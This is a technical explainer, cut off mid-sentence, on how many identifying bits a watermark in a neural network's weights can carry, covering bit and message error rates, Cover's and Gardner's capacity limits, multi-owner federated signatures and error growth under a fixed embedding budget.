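# How many signature bits a neural network's weights can carry, and how errors grow with message length

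## What a multi-bit signature is and how its errors are counted

A multi-bit signature, which many researchers call a multi-bit watermark, is a string of bits that a developer writes into a trained neural network and can read back later with a secret key. For example, a company that licenses a language model to many customers can trace leaks by putting a different signature in each customer's copy. If a copy turns up on a file-sharing site, the company reads the signature to find out whose copy it was.

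Such leaks have happened. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, yet it appeared on BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He added that the leaked copy was "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory.

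A message of J bits can distinguish 2^J customers, so 14 bits are enough for 10,000. Developers may want more, partly because customers may pool their copies and average the weights to obscure the messages that identify them. In a test with 10,000 licensees, Liu and colleagues found that a 16-bit code did not let the owner reliably trace even two customers who had done this, while a 64-bit code worked for groups of up to eight. A developer may also add redundant bits for an error-correcting code, which can correct some wrong bits. The embedded length, L bits, is then greater than the J bits of the identity message; otherwise the two are equal.

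### Writing and reading the bits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input. A typical language model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input. A signature can be in either the weights or the activations, but the developer always puts it there by changing weights. A network usually has room for a signature. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) points out that networks tend to have more parameters than their tasks require, so many slightly different settings work about equally well.

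Embedding is the act of writing the bits in. (In language models the word also means the list of numbers that stands for a word or token, which is a different thing.) Extraction is reading them back, and the key is the secret information that extraction requires. An early scheme for image classifiers, by Uchida and colleagues in 2017, shows how the parts fit together. The key is a table X of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each of N chosen weights by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

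s_j = X_j1·w_1 + X_j2·w_2 + … + X_jN·w_N

If the sum is zero or more, the bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The owner writes the bits by adding a penalty to the training objective that pushes each sum to the correct side of zero while the network learns its task. All the bits share the same weights in this design, but they stay separable because long random rows are nearly at right angles to one another.

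*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applies a related method to language models without retraining. Its key assigns a separate group of weights to each bit and a random plus or minus sign to each weight. If a group's signed sum is not on the correct side of zero by a chosen margin, the program shifts some of the weights slightly until it is. A bit's carrier is the weights, direction or activation that holds it.

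*SEAL* (2025) describes putting the signature in a model's activations instead. The model is edited so that its internal representation of a word such as "Paris" lines up with a secret bit vector, while it still answers the factual question with "France". The owner then runs chosen examples through the model and measures how closely the activations match the vector.

Both of these readings are white-box, meaning that the owner has the weights and can inspect the activations. In a black-box reading, the owner sees only the model's outputs, for instance because the suspect model runs behind somebody else's online service. Liu and colleagues designed a signature that can be read either way. It is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A customer's code has 16 positions with four possible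 values each, equivalent to 32 bits. The developer trains 64 small weight adjustments, one for each value at each position, and adds the 16 that match a customer's code to that customer's copy. A secret trigger phrase in front of a prompt then makes the router pick the expert that represents the value at one position. A white-box reader watches the router or looks for the adjustments in the weights. A black-box reader builds candidate models with different codes and checks which one best predicts the suspect model's text. Using only that text, this took 128 queries per copy.

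### Presence marks and watermarks in text

A zero-bit watermark carries no message, because there is only one possible mark. Its detector reports only whether a model contains that mark. Li and colleagues observe that zero-bit marks generally withstand more damage than multi-bit ones. A zero-bit mark may be all an owner needs in a plain ownership dispute, but it does not identify the customer who leaked a copy.

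A developer can avoid this problem by giving every customer a separate mark and testing for each in turn. *EmbTracker* (2026) does this for language models that several clients train jointly. Each client's copy responds to its own set of trigger queries, and the server tries the clients' triggers on a suspect model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise gives each user a separate key for a mark in the weights. However, the work and the chance of at least one false match both grow with the number of customers tested. A 14-bit message can instead identify any one of 10,000 customers in a single reading.

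Watermarks in generated text are a separate subject, although the vocabulary overlaps. They hide the message in the choice of words, usually by having the software that picks each next token favour some candidates according to a key, so their capacity depends on the text. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) defines capacity as the largest number of bits per token that a decoder can recover with an error probability that approaches zero as the text gets longer, provided the watermark leaves the model's average word choice unchanged. For an idealised model in which every next token is an even choice between two random candidates, it gives a limit of about 0.28 bits per token, or about 84 bits in 300 tokens. Practical schemes carry less. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an 89.8% match rate for 32-bit messages in 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier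 method, BiMark.

These per-token figures don't apply to a signature in the weights. A text's capacity grows roughly in proportion to its length, but a model file's capacity is fixed when the developer releases it. Further queries can make a black-box reading more certain, but they don't lengthen the stored message. A customer who holds the weights can also avoid a text watermark by running different sampling software, as Liu and colleagues note, but that doesn't remove a signature in the weights.

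### Bit errors and message errors

The bit error rate (BER) is the share of embedded bits that the reader gets wrong. A perfect reading has a BER of 0, and 0.5 is the expected result of random guessing. Some papers instead report the share of bits read correctly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used an unusually high learning rate to fine-tune a model carrying a 32-bit signature, then measured an extraction rate of 90.625%. This means 29 of the 32 bits were read correctly, for a BER of 9.4%.

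A customer number extracted with more than 90% of its bits correct can still have three wrong bits, which makes it the wrong number and possibly somebody else's. Tracing a leak therefore depends on the message error rate, the probability that at least one bit of the final message is wrong. Gilani and colleagues judge their text watermark by whole messages for this reason. Readers need to check whether a reported percentage refers to bits or whole messages. BiMark's 20.8% must count whole messages, because guessing alone would get about half the bits right.

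One formula connects the two rates if the errors are independent. Suppose each of L bits comes out wrong with probability p, whatever happens to the others. Any one bit is right with probability 1 − p. All L are right with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times, so

message error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p = 0.5%, one bit in 200 is wrong on average. The chance that all 64 bits of a message are right is 0.995^64, or about 0.73, so the message fails about 27% of the time. At 1,024 bits, the chance is 0.995^1,024, or about 0.006, and the message fails more than 99% of the time. The error rate per bit is the same, but more bits have to be right, and on average about five of the 1,024 will be wrong.

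| Embedded length | BER 0.5% | BER 0.1% | BER 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 64 bits | 27.4% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 256 bits | 72.3% | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 bits | 99.4% | 64.1% | 9.7% |

The table gives the message error rate with no error correction. While L × p is small, the message error rate is close to that product, so doubling the length roughly doubles the failures. A message error rate of 1% allows one wrong bit in about 6,400 for a 64-bit message and one in about 100,000 for a 1,024-bit message. A scheme with the same small BER at both lengths can therefore give its owner a usable customer number at 64 bits and one that is almost never right at 1,024 bits.

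Liu and colleagues published enough detail to check the formula against real models. Their code has 16 positions with four values each, and the same reasoning applies to positions as to bits. In one experiment they left out the training step that keeps the weight adjustments from interfering with one another. The reader got 96.0% of positions right but recovered the full code from only 25 of 50 copies, close to the 26 the formula predicts. When they assigned experts to values at random instead of screening them first, the reader got 87.1% of positions right and recovered 3 of 50 full codes, against a prediction of five or six. Their full method recovered 234 of 240 codes from text output alone. The published percentages work out to six wrong positions among 3,840, one for each failed code, and six failures is also what the formula predicts if errors are independent.

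Errors may not be independent. For a given BER, errors that cluster in a few copies spoil fewer messages than errors scattered evenly. Suppose that 99 copies in 100 can be read perfectly and the last is so damaged that its bits are random guesses. The BER over all the copies is again 0.5%, but only about 1% of messages fail, at any length beyond a few bits. Whatever the pattern of errors, the message error rate cannot exceed L × p. At 64 bits and a BER of 0.5%, this limit is 32%, not far above the 27% for independent errors.

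The probability p is taken over the copies, keys and messages an owner might use, and over whatever has happened to a copy since its release. A white-box reader who applies the same key to the same weights twice gets the same bits, errors included. The owner can read every copy before release and repair any bit that failed. Li and colleagues remark that several schemes let the reader recover the message without error as long as nobody alters the weights. The remaining errors come from later changes to the model, from the limits of black-box reading, or from an attempt to write more bits than the weights can hold.

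### Fidelity and capacity

Fidelity is how closely the signed model's behaviour matches that of the unsigned one. Researchers measure it with scores on standard tests and with perplexity, which gauges how poorly a model predicts a given text, among other measures. Averages can hide large changes in individual results. Liu and colleagues' signed models kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy across four tests. But on reading comprehension, one of the five models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dropped from 45.7% to 38.3%, while another, Qwen3, rose from 63.8% to 67.3%.

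Capacity is the largest number of message bits that the owner can recover reliably under stated limits on fidelity and on disturbance, meaning anything that alters the model between writing and reading. Zhang and colleagues read every bit correctly from a model quantised to 8 bits per weight but lost some at 4 bits, so the same signature can be within capacity for one disturbance and over it for another. Li and colleagues draw the relation between capacity, fidelity and robustness as a triangle. Spreading each bit over more weights makes it more robust but leaves less room for other bits.

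Li and colleagues use "capacity" for the length of the message, a common looser sense that makes some published figures easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues recovered 512-bit signatures without error, and *SEAL* reports successful extraction with up to 1,024 bits. Results like these give a lower bound on capacity at the settings tested, but not the maximum. An error-free result from only a few trials is also not strong evidence of reliability. If errors were independent and the true BER were 0.6%, about 95% of 512-bit messages would fail, but a single reading would still come out perfect about one time in twenty.

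### What stays fixed as the message grows

The formula takes p as given. In practice p may itself change with L, and how it changes depends on what the owner holds constant while adding bits. There are three cases:

- With a fixed number of weights, every further bit places another demand on the same weights, and beyond some length no setting of them can meet all the demands at once.
- With a fixed total change, known as the embedding budget and measured as the sum of the squared changes to the weights, each bit gets a smaller share as the message grows, and the BER rises.
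- With fixed resources per bit, each further bit brings its own carrier and its own share of change, so the BER can stay level while the total change to the model grows and the message error rate climbs as in the table above.

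## The limit set by the number of weights

When a signature consists of the signs of random sums, a fixed set of weights can hold about two bits per weight, if the weights serve no other purpose. Some image classifiers have come close, holding 1.78 bits per weight without errors, but others failed at about the same ratio.

### How training writes the bits

In the scheme from the previous section, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) put the signature in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and the layer they used most has 64 filters of 576 weights each. The order of the filters is arbitrary, because the network works just as well if they are shuffled and the next layer is rearranged to match. Uchida and colleagues therefore average the 64 filters, which leaves M = 576 numbers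 that shuffling does not change. These averages are the weights w that the key is applied to.

The key X has L rows and M columns. Every entry is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, the sign of row j's sum, s_j, gives bit j. To write the message, the owner trains the network to minimise

E = E_0 + λ·E_R

where E_0 is the ordinary classification loss, λ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments) and E_R is the embedding loss:

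E_R = −Σ [b_j·log y_j + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j)], with y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j))

Here b_j is the bit the owner wants. If it is 1 and the sum is 3, the penalty for that bit is 0.05; if the sum is −3, the penalty is 3.05. At each training step, the penalty moves the weights in proportion to (b_j − y_j) times row j, added up over all the bits. A bit whose sum is on the wrong side of zero therefore moves the weights strongly along its own row, and a bit whose sum is well inside the right side barely moves them. The key stays fixed during training.

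Uchida and colleagues compared direct, difference and random keys, using a 256-bit signature. A direct key ties each bit to the sign of a single weight, and a difference key ties it to the difference between two. The network misclassified 8.21% of test images with the direct key, 8.37% with the difference key and 7.97% with the random key, compared with 8.04% without a signature. The direct and difference keys also visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, which could reveal the signature. The random key did not, so the researchers used it in their later tests.

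The test message was always a string of ones. With a random key, this message is no easier to embed than any other, because each row of the key is as likely to be drawn as its negative.

A small case shows the steps. Take three weights, w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a key with two rows, (1, −2, 0.5) and (−1, 1, 2). The sums are

s_1 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6

s_2 = −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.5

so the weights read 11 before anybody signs them. To write 10, the owner has to make s_2 negative. Subtracting 0.1 times the second row gives w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.2). Now s_2 = −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.1 and s_1 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the weights read 10. The change for bit 2 also moved s_1, because the two rows are not at right angles. Here that did no harm. With hundreds of rows, many of these side effects push other bits towards the wrong side, and training has to find a compromise.

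### The capacity experiments

Uchida and colleagues wrote messages of 256 to 2,048 bits into three layers, whose averaged filters have 576, 1,152 and 2,304 weights. They trained each network from scratch on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The 2017 paper reported test errors and embedding losses, and *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018) added the bit error rates.

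| Weights M | Bits L | L/M | Test error | Embedding loss | BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 256 | 0.44 | 7.97% | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 576 | 512 | 0.89 | 8.47% | 0.0008 | 0 |
| 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | 8.43% | 0.067 | 0 |
| 576 | 2,048 | 3.56 | 8.17% | 0.535 | 28% |
| 1,152 | 256 | 0.22 | 7.98% | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 1,152 | 512 | 0.44 | 8.22% | 0.0008 | 0 |
| 1,152 | 1,024 | 0.89 | 8.12% | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | 8.93% | 0.037 | 0 |
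| 2,304 | 256 | 0.11 | 7.92% | 0.011 | 0 |
| 2,304 | 512 | 0.22 | 7.84% | 0.013 | 0 |
| 2,304 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 7.84% | 0.015 | 0 |
| 2,304 | 2,048 | 0.89 | 7.75% | 0.031 | 0 |

The losses are evidently averages per bit. A bit whose sum is exactly zero has a loss of 0.69, so the total over 256 unwritten bits would be more than 170, but Nagai and colleagues list 1.07 for such a case.

Only one of the twelve messages has errors. The test error shows no steady trend with message length. With 10,000 test images, chance moves an error rate near 8% by about 0.3 percentage points, so most of the differences are too small to be meaningful. The embedding loss is more informative, rising about 80-fold in the smallest layer between 512 and 1,024 bits, although every bit still reads correctly.

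Nagai and colleagues concluded that an owner should embed fewer bits than there are weights, because beyond that point the problem becomes "overdetermined". The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues lists zero errors for messages of up to 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits in the three layers, and error rates of 26% to 29% for the longer messages it covers. The longest error-free message in each layer has 1.78 bits per weight, so Li and colleagues concluded instead that a message can have more bits than there are weights, and they credited the random key.

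### Why the limit is 2M and not M

The survey is right about the limit. "Overdetermined" describes a set of equations. If the owner wanted every sum to equal an exact value, M weights could in general satisfy at most M such equations. But a bit only requires its sum to be on one side of zero, which is an inequality, and many inequalities can share a solution.

With three weights, every possible setting is a point in three-dimensional space. Each row of the key defines a plane through the origin, and the corresponding message bit is 1 for points on one side and 0 for points on the other. Two planes divide the space into four regions, one for each two-bit message, and a third plane can divide each of those in two, making eight. A fourth plane through the origin can cut at most six of the eight, which gives 14 regions for 16 possible messages, so at least two messages have no setting that produces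 them. If the fourth row is the sum of the first three, the missing messages are 1110 and 0001, because the fourth weighted sum is the total of the other three and must be positive when they are all positive and negative when they are all negative.

The same step works in any number of dimensions. Let C(L, M) be the number of regions that L planes make in a space of M weights. A new plane is itself a space with M − 1 dimensions, and the L old planes cut it into C(L, M − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so

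C(L + 1, M) = C(L, M) + C(L, M − 1)

Working this out from a single plane gives the function-counting theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965:

C(L, M) = 2·[ (L−1 choose 0) + (L−1 choose 1) + … + (L−1 choose M−1) ]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The formula holds whenever no set of M or fewer rows is linearly dependent, which is practically certain for a random key. When L is at most M, the count is 2^L and the owner can write every message. Beyond that, some messages are impossible. The share that remains possible is C(L, M)/2^L, which equals the probability that L − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most M − 1 heads. At L = 2M this is exactly one half.

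When the number of weights, M, is large, the share of messages that the weights can carry drops sharply around 2M bits. With 576 weights, the share is 99.997% at 1,024 bits, 50% at 1,152 bits (2M) and 8% at 1,200 bits. At 2,048 bits it is practically zero. A message longer than M bits is therefore not guaranteed to fit, but almost all messages do until the length approaches 2M.

Using a random key affects this limit, as the survey suggested. A direct key can store one bit in the sign of each of the M weights, so its limit is M bits.

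The same threshold appears in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The embedding loss is a logistic regression in which the key's rows are the data points, the message bits are the outcomes and the network's weights are the coefficients. According to *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018), Cover's result implies that, for large random data, a dividing plane almost surely exists if the number of coefficients is more than half the number of data points, and almost surely does not if it is less. For a signature, the condition for a dividing plane to almost surely exist is L < 2M.

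As *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains, a logistic regression has a finite best fit only if no plane separates the outcomes. So if a message fits, the embedding loss can fall towards zero as the weights grow, and only the classification loss and other limits on the weights stop it. If the message does not fit, the loss has a minimum above zero, where some bits are still wrong.

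### Measurements on both sides of 2M

The 2018 table has no lengths between 1.78M and 3.56M. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) tested lengths just above 2M and also tried other networks in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*. The column of messages that fit is calculated from Cover's formula.

| Network | Weights M | Bits L | L/M | Messages that fit | Measured BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
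| Wide ResNet | 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | 576 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8% | 15.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | 1,152 | 2,400 | 2.08 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | 2,304 | 4,800 | 2.08 | 0.3% | 11.9% |
| VGG-16 | 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 576 | 1,000 | 1.74 | over 99.9% | 12.9% |
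| ResNet-34 | 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 13.1% |

In the wide residual network, the type Uchida and colleagues had used, errors began between 1.78 and 2.08 bits per weight in all three layers, as the theorem predicts. Signing the three layers together gave the same result, with no errors for 7,168 bits in 4,032 weights and a BER of 13.1% for 8,400 bits.

Above the limit, training gets more bits wrong than necessary. With 1,200 bits and 576 weights, the owner could leave out 100 bits and write the other 1,100, which would succeed about 94% of the time. About half of the omitted bits would still be right by chance, giving a BER of about 4%. Training produced a BER of 15.7%. This is probably because the embedding loss penalises a badly wrong sum much more than a slightly wrong one, though each gives one wrong bit. Training would then leave many sums slightly wrong instead of a few badly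 wrong.

The two failures below the limit, in ResNet-50 and ResNet-34, need another explanation, since almost any message of that length fits. One possibility is that training did not push the weights strongly enough towards fitting the message. Li, Tondi and Barni tested this directly in their 2020 experiments, with 1,024 bits in 576 weights. They multiplied each sum by a constant inside the formula for y_j, which changes the strength of that push but not which messages fit. With a constant of 1, the BER was 7.3% and the test error 12.1%. With 5, the BER fell to 0.5%, and with 10 it was zero and the test error was 8.9%. Nagai and colleagues had no bit errors at the same length with a constant of 1, but they started training at a learning rate ten times higher. The other possibility is that classifying images used some of the freedom in the two ResNets' weights, leaving too little to fit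 the message.

The 2M limit also depends on reading each bit from the sign of a sum. Li, Tondi and Barni proposed dividing the number line into strips about 0.31 wide that stand alternately for 0 and 1. A sum of −8 then only has to move to the nearest strip for the right bit instead of past zero. With this rule they read 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits from the three layers without error, where the sign rule had failed. Weights of unlimited size and precision could in principle satisfy such a rule for any number of bits, but the strips are so narrow that a shift of about 0.16 changes the bit of a sum in the middle of one. The survey lists errors of 5% for this rule at 2,048 bits in 576 weights and 23% at 4,096.

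### Holding each bit with a margin

Cover's theorem counts a bit as written even if its sum is barely on the right side of zero, and a tiny change to the weights could flip it. An owner may want each sum to clear zero by a margin. Doubling every weight doubles every sum without making the signature any safer in proportion, so the margin has to be relative to the overall size of the weights:

t_j·s_j / |w| ≥ κ

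Here t_j is +1 if bit j is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are independent of the key, s_j/|w| follows a standard normal distribution. A margin of κ = 1 therefore requires every sum to be on the correct side of zero by at least one standard deviation of a random sum.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out in 1988 how many such demands M weights can meet when both numbers are large:

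L/M = 1 / [ (1 + κ²)·Φ(κ) + κ·φ(κ) ]

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at κ and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of κ. Gardner used a method from statistical physics that was not fully rigorous, and Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi published a proof in 2003.

The expression in square brackets is the average squared shortfall of a random sum from the margin κ, where a sum that reaches the margin has a shortfall of zero. Gardner's limit is reached when the total squared shortfall of all L bits equals the number of weights, M. With κ = 0, half of the sums are on the wrong side and the average squared shortfall is one half, so L/2 = M, or L = 2M, which is Cover's threshold again.

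| Margin κ | Largest L/M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 |

For large margins the limit is close to 1/(1 + κ²), so doubling the margin cuts the number of bits to about a quarter.

The formula also gives the best margin for a message of known length. With 576 weights, it is about 1.14 for 256 bits, 0.56 for 512 and 0.075 for 1,024. This helps explain the 80-fold rise in embedding loss in the 2018 table, because the 1,024-bit message fits but many of its sums must be close to zero. Nagai and colleagues' advice to keep L below M is therefore sensible, though not for the reason they gave. At L = M the owner can still have a margin of about 0.47, but the margin falls to zero as L approaches 2M. These margins affect how quickly errors grow when something disturbs the weights, as the next section explains.

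### Several owners signing the same weights

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains its own copy, and a server repeatedly averages the copies. In *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021), every participant uses its own key to write a private signature into the shared model. The signatures are written into the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. Each parameter multiplies the signal in one of the network's channels. The chosen layers contain 896 of these parameters in the image classifier AlexNet, 2,048 in ResNet-18 and 2,304 in the small language model DistilBERT.

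Two signatures can conflict if their owners use the same key. If one owner wanted 010 and the other 101, every sum would have to be both positive and negative. With different random keys, the signatures together act like a single message with a longer key. If each of K owners writes N bits, the combined message has L = KN bits.

The first part of the FedIPR theorem is that some setting of the weights satisfies every owner if L is at most M and the rows of all the keys are linearly independent. The proof uses Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities, which implies that either some setting puts all the sums on the correct side, or some of the rows, after a change of sign for each 0 bit, cancel out when added with positive multipliers. Independent rows cannot cancel, so the setting exists.

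If L is greater than M, some setting has an average BER of at most

(L − M) / (2L)

In the proof, M of the bits are exactly right, and half of the rest are right by chance, on average over random keys. The bound is therefore not guaranteed for each key.

This result is correct but weaker than it could be. For ten owners with 100 bits each and 600 parameters, the bound is 20%. By Cover's theorem, though, all 1,000 bits almost certainly fit, because 1,000 is well below 1,200. The same reasoning, with 2M bits satisfied in place of M, gives a tighter bound of about 1/2 − M/L once L exceeds 2M, and about zero below that. Both bounds can be compared with measurements for ten owners whose training data were moderately uneven:

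| Network | M | Total bits L | L/M | FedIPR bound on BER | Bound from Cover's theorem | Measured BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 896 | 500 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 896 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 5.2% | 0 | 0.4% |
| AlexNet | 896 | 1,500 | 1.67 | 20.1% | 0 | 5.8% |
| AlexNet | 896 | 2,000 | 2.23 | 27.6% | 5.2% | 12.9% |
| AlexNet | 896 | 3,000 | 3.35 | 35.1% | 20.1% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
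| ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 3,000 | 1.46 | 15.9% | 0 | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 4,000 | 1.95 | 24.4% | 0 | 19.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 5,000 | 2.44 | 29.5% | 9.0% | 22.0% |

Every measurement above L = M is better than the FedIPR bound, often much better, but worse than Cover's theorem allows. Both bounds concern the best possible setting of the weights, which training might not find.

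When L is below M, errors are rare but still matter to an owner who needs the whole message. With 100 bits per owner in ResNet-18, the BER was 0.4%. If the errors are independent, about a third of the owners would have at least one wrong bit in their signature.

All the owners also have to embed their signatures at the same time. When Nagai and colleagues embedded one 256-bit signature in 576 weights and then added a second, 31% of the first signature's bits came out wrong, even though 576 weights can easily hold 512 bits.

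### Weights that also do the model's task

Cover's and Gardner's limits assume that the weights can take any values. A real model's weights also have to classify images or predict text, and many settings that hold the message would ruin its performance. If the task fixes the weights in some directions and leaves d directions free, the limit falls from 2M to about 2d. It falls further if the weights can move only a short way in the free directions. In ResNet-50, 1,000 bits did not fit in 576 weights. If the task alone caused this failure, it must have left fewer than about 500 directions free.

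Li, Fan and colleagues qualify their theorem in the same way. Their proof lets the weights range over the whole space, whereas training for the main task may confine them to part of it. They attribute the errors below L = M to the main task. Embedding signatures also reduced accuracy on that task, with ResNet-18 falling from 76.5% to 74.3% on a 100-class image test when 20 owners embedded 100 bits each.

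An experiment by Uchida and colleagues shows that the effect of a message on a network's accuracy depends on which way the weights move to hold it. They took a trained network with 576 weights in the chosen layer and wrote 256 bits, well below any of the limits, by looking for a small change to the weights that would hold the message, without training on images at the same time. With a weak penalty for wrong bits, 32% of the bits were wrong. With a penalty ten times stronger, every bit was right, but the test error rose from 8.0% to 10.6%. When they trained the network to classify images and hold the message together, the same number of bits caused no measurable rise in test error. Many settings of the weights hold the message, and training on both goals finds one that also classifies images well.

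The averaging in their scheme probably helps as well. The 576 averages are computed from 36,864 separate weights, so training can adjust individual filters for the task while their averages carry the signature. FedIPR's scale parameters don't allow this, because each is a single number that affects a whole channel. This may be why small errors appear in FedIPR even at half a bit per parameter.

In language models, the number of weights rarely limits the message. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its sign limit is about 33 million bits. Even if the task left only one direction in a thousand free, there would be room for about 33,000 bits. The longest language-model signatures described so far have 512 and 1,024 bits. An owner who signs a finished language model is more likely to be limited by how much the weights may be changed.

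## The limit set by the total change allowed

When the embedding budget (the total squared change to the weights) is fixed, the bit error rate rises with the length of the message. The amount of information the owner can recover also approaches a limit as the message gets longer.

### The error rate under a fixed budget

The simplest case is one bit stored in M weights. The key determines a random direction u, a list of M numbers whose squares add up to 1. The owner adds a times u to the weights to write a 1, and subtracts it to write a 0. Either way, the squared changes to the weights add up to a².

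To read the bit, the owner subtracts the original weights from those of the suspect copy, multiplies each difference by the matching number in u and adds up the results. If nothing has disturbed the copy, the sum is a or −a. If a later disturbance adds an independent random amount with variance σ² to every weight, the noise in the sum also has variance σ², because the squares of the numbers in u add up to 1. The owner misreads the bit when the noise is larger than a and has the opposite sign to the undisturbed sum. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of this error is Q(a/σ), where Q(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of x.

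For L bits, the owner needs L directions. If they are all at right angles, the bits do not affect one another and their squared changes simply add up. A total budget of P then leaves P/L for each bit, so a = √(P/L) and

BER = Q(√(S/L)), with S = P/σ²

S compares the budget for the whole signature with the noise on a single weight, so it can be large even when the change to each weight is tiny. In a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, S = 1,000 means that the typical change to a weight is less than a hundredth of the typical noise. The signature can still be read because its contributions add up in the same direction, while those of the noise mostly cancel.

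| Embedded length | BER at S = 1,000 | Message error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 128 bits | 0.26% | 28% |
| 256 bits | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| 1,024 bits | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 bits | 31% | over 99.9% |

The message error rates assume independent errors and no error correction. Going from 64 to 256 bits only halves each bit's strength relative to the noise, from 4.0 standard deviations to 2.0. But the tail of the bell curve is so steep in this range that the bit error rate rises about 600-fold, and the signature goes from almost always working to almost never working.

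The disturbance does not have to be random. People who alter the weights without the key cannot target the key's directions, so their changes act like noise along each direction, with σ² equal to the total squared alteration divided by M. The formula is less reliable if the disturbance depends on the signature. Rounding, for example, can give a slightly shifted weight the same value it would have had without the shift.

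Squared change is also only a rough measure of lost fidelity, because the direction of a change can matter more than its size, as with the image classifiers in the previous section. The law gives the error rate for a chosen P, but the owner has to test the model to find out how large a P it can tolerate.

### The price of a constant error rate

An owner can keep the BER constant by giving every bit the same squared change c. The BER is then Q(√(c/σ²)) for any message length L, but the total squared change, P = Lc, grows with L. Going from 64 to 1,024 bits requires 16 times the total squared change, or four times the typical change to each weight.

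To also hold the message error rate at 1%, the owner needs S of about 830 for a 64-bit signature and about 18,700 for a 1,024-bit one, 22 times as much for 16 times as many bits. S grows only slightly faster than the number of bits because a slightly stronger bit is much less likely to fail. In the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the longer signature would still change a typical weight by only about a thirtieth as much as the disturbance does.

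### Interference between the bits

Random directions are only nearly at right angles. In M dimensions, the overlap between two of them, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is typically about 1/√M. When the owner reads one bit, each of the other L − 1 bits therefore adds a small amount to the sum, positive or negative at random. These amounts have a combined variance of about

L × (P/L) × (1/M) = P/M

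Adding this to the outside noise gives

BER ≈ Q(√[ (P/L) / (σ² + P/M) ])

With no outside noise at all, σ² is zero and the budget cancels out:

BER ≈ Q(√(M/L))

A larger budget cannot remove these errors, because it strengthens the interference as much as the bits. For 256 bits in 576 weights, the formula gives a BER of 6.7%, or about 17 wrong bits in an undisturbed model. The BER rises to 16% when there are as many bits as weights.

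Uchida and colleagues had no errors with 256 bits in 576 weights because their training corrects for the overlaps between directions, whereas adding up the directions does not. An owner can also correct for the overlaps directly by solving for the smallest change that gives every sum its intended value. This is possible when the number of bits, L, is less than the number of weights, M, and on average it multiplies the squared change by about 1/(1 − L/M). For 256 bits in 576 weights, that is an increase of 80%. The increase becomes very large as L approaches M, although a smaller change is enough if each sum only needs to be on the correct side of zero.

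Interference matters most in small layers. With S = 1,000 and 64 bits, it raises the BER in a layer of 576 weights from 0.004% to 0.8%. In the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it adds less than 0.01% to the noise variance, and the simple law holds almost exactly.

### How much information a fixed budget can carry

An error-correcting code can recover some of the information in a signature with a high BER. How much it recovers depends on whether the owner reduces each sum to a 0 or a 1 (hard decisions) or keeps the sums themselves (soft values). With soft values, bits whose sums are farther from zero count for more.

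With hard decisions, a bit that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits of information, where

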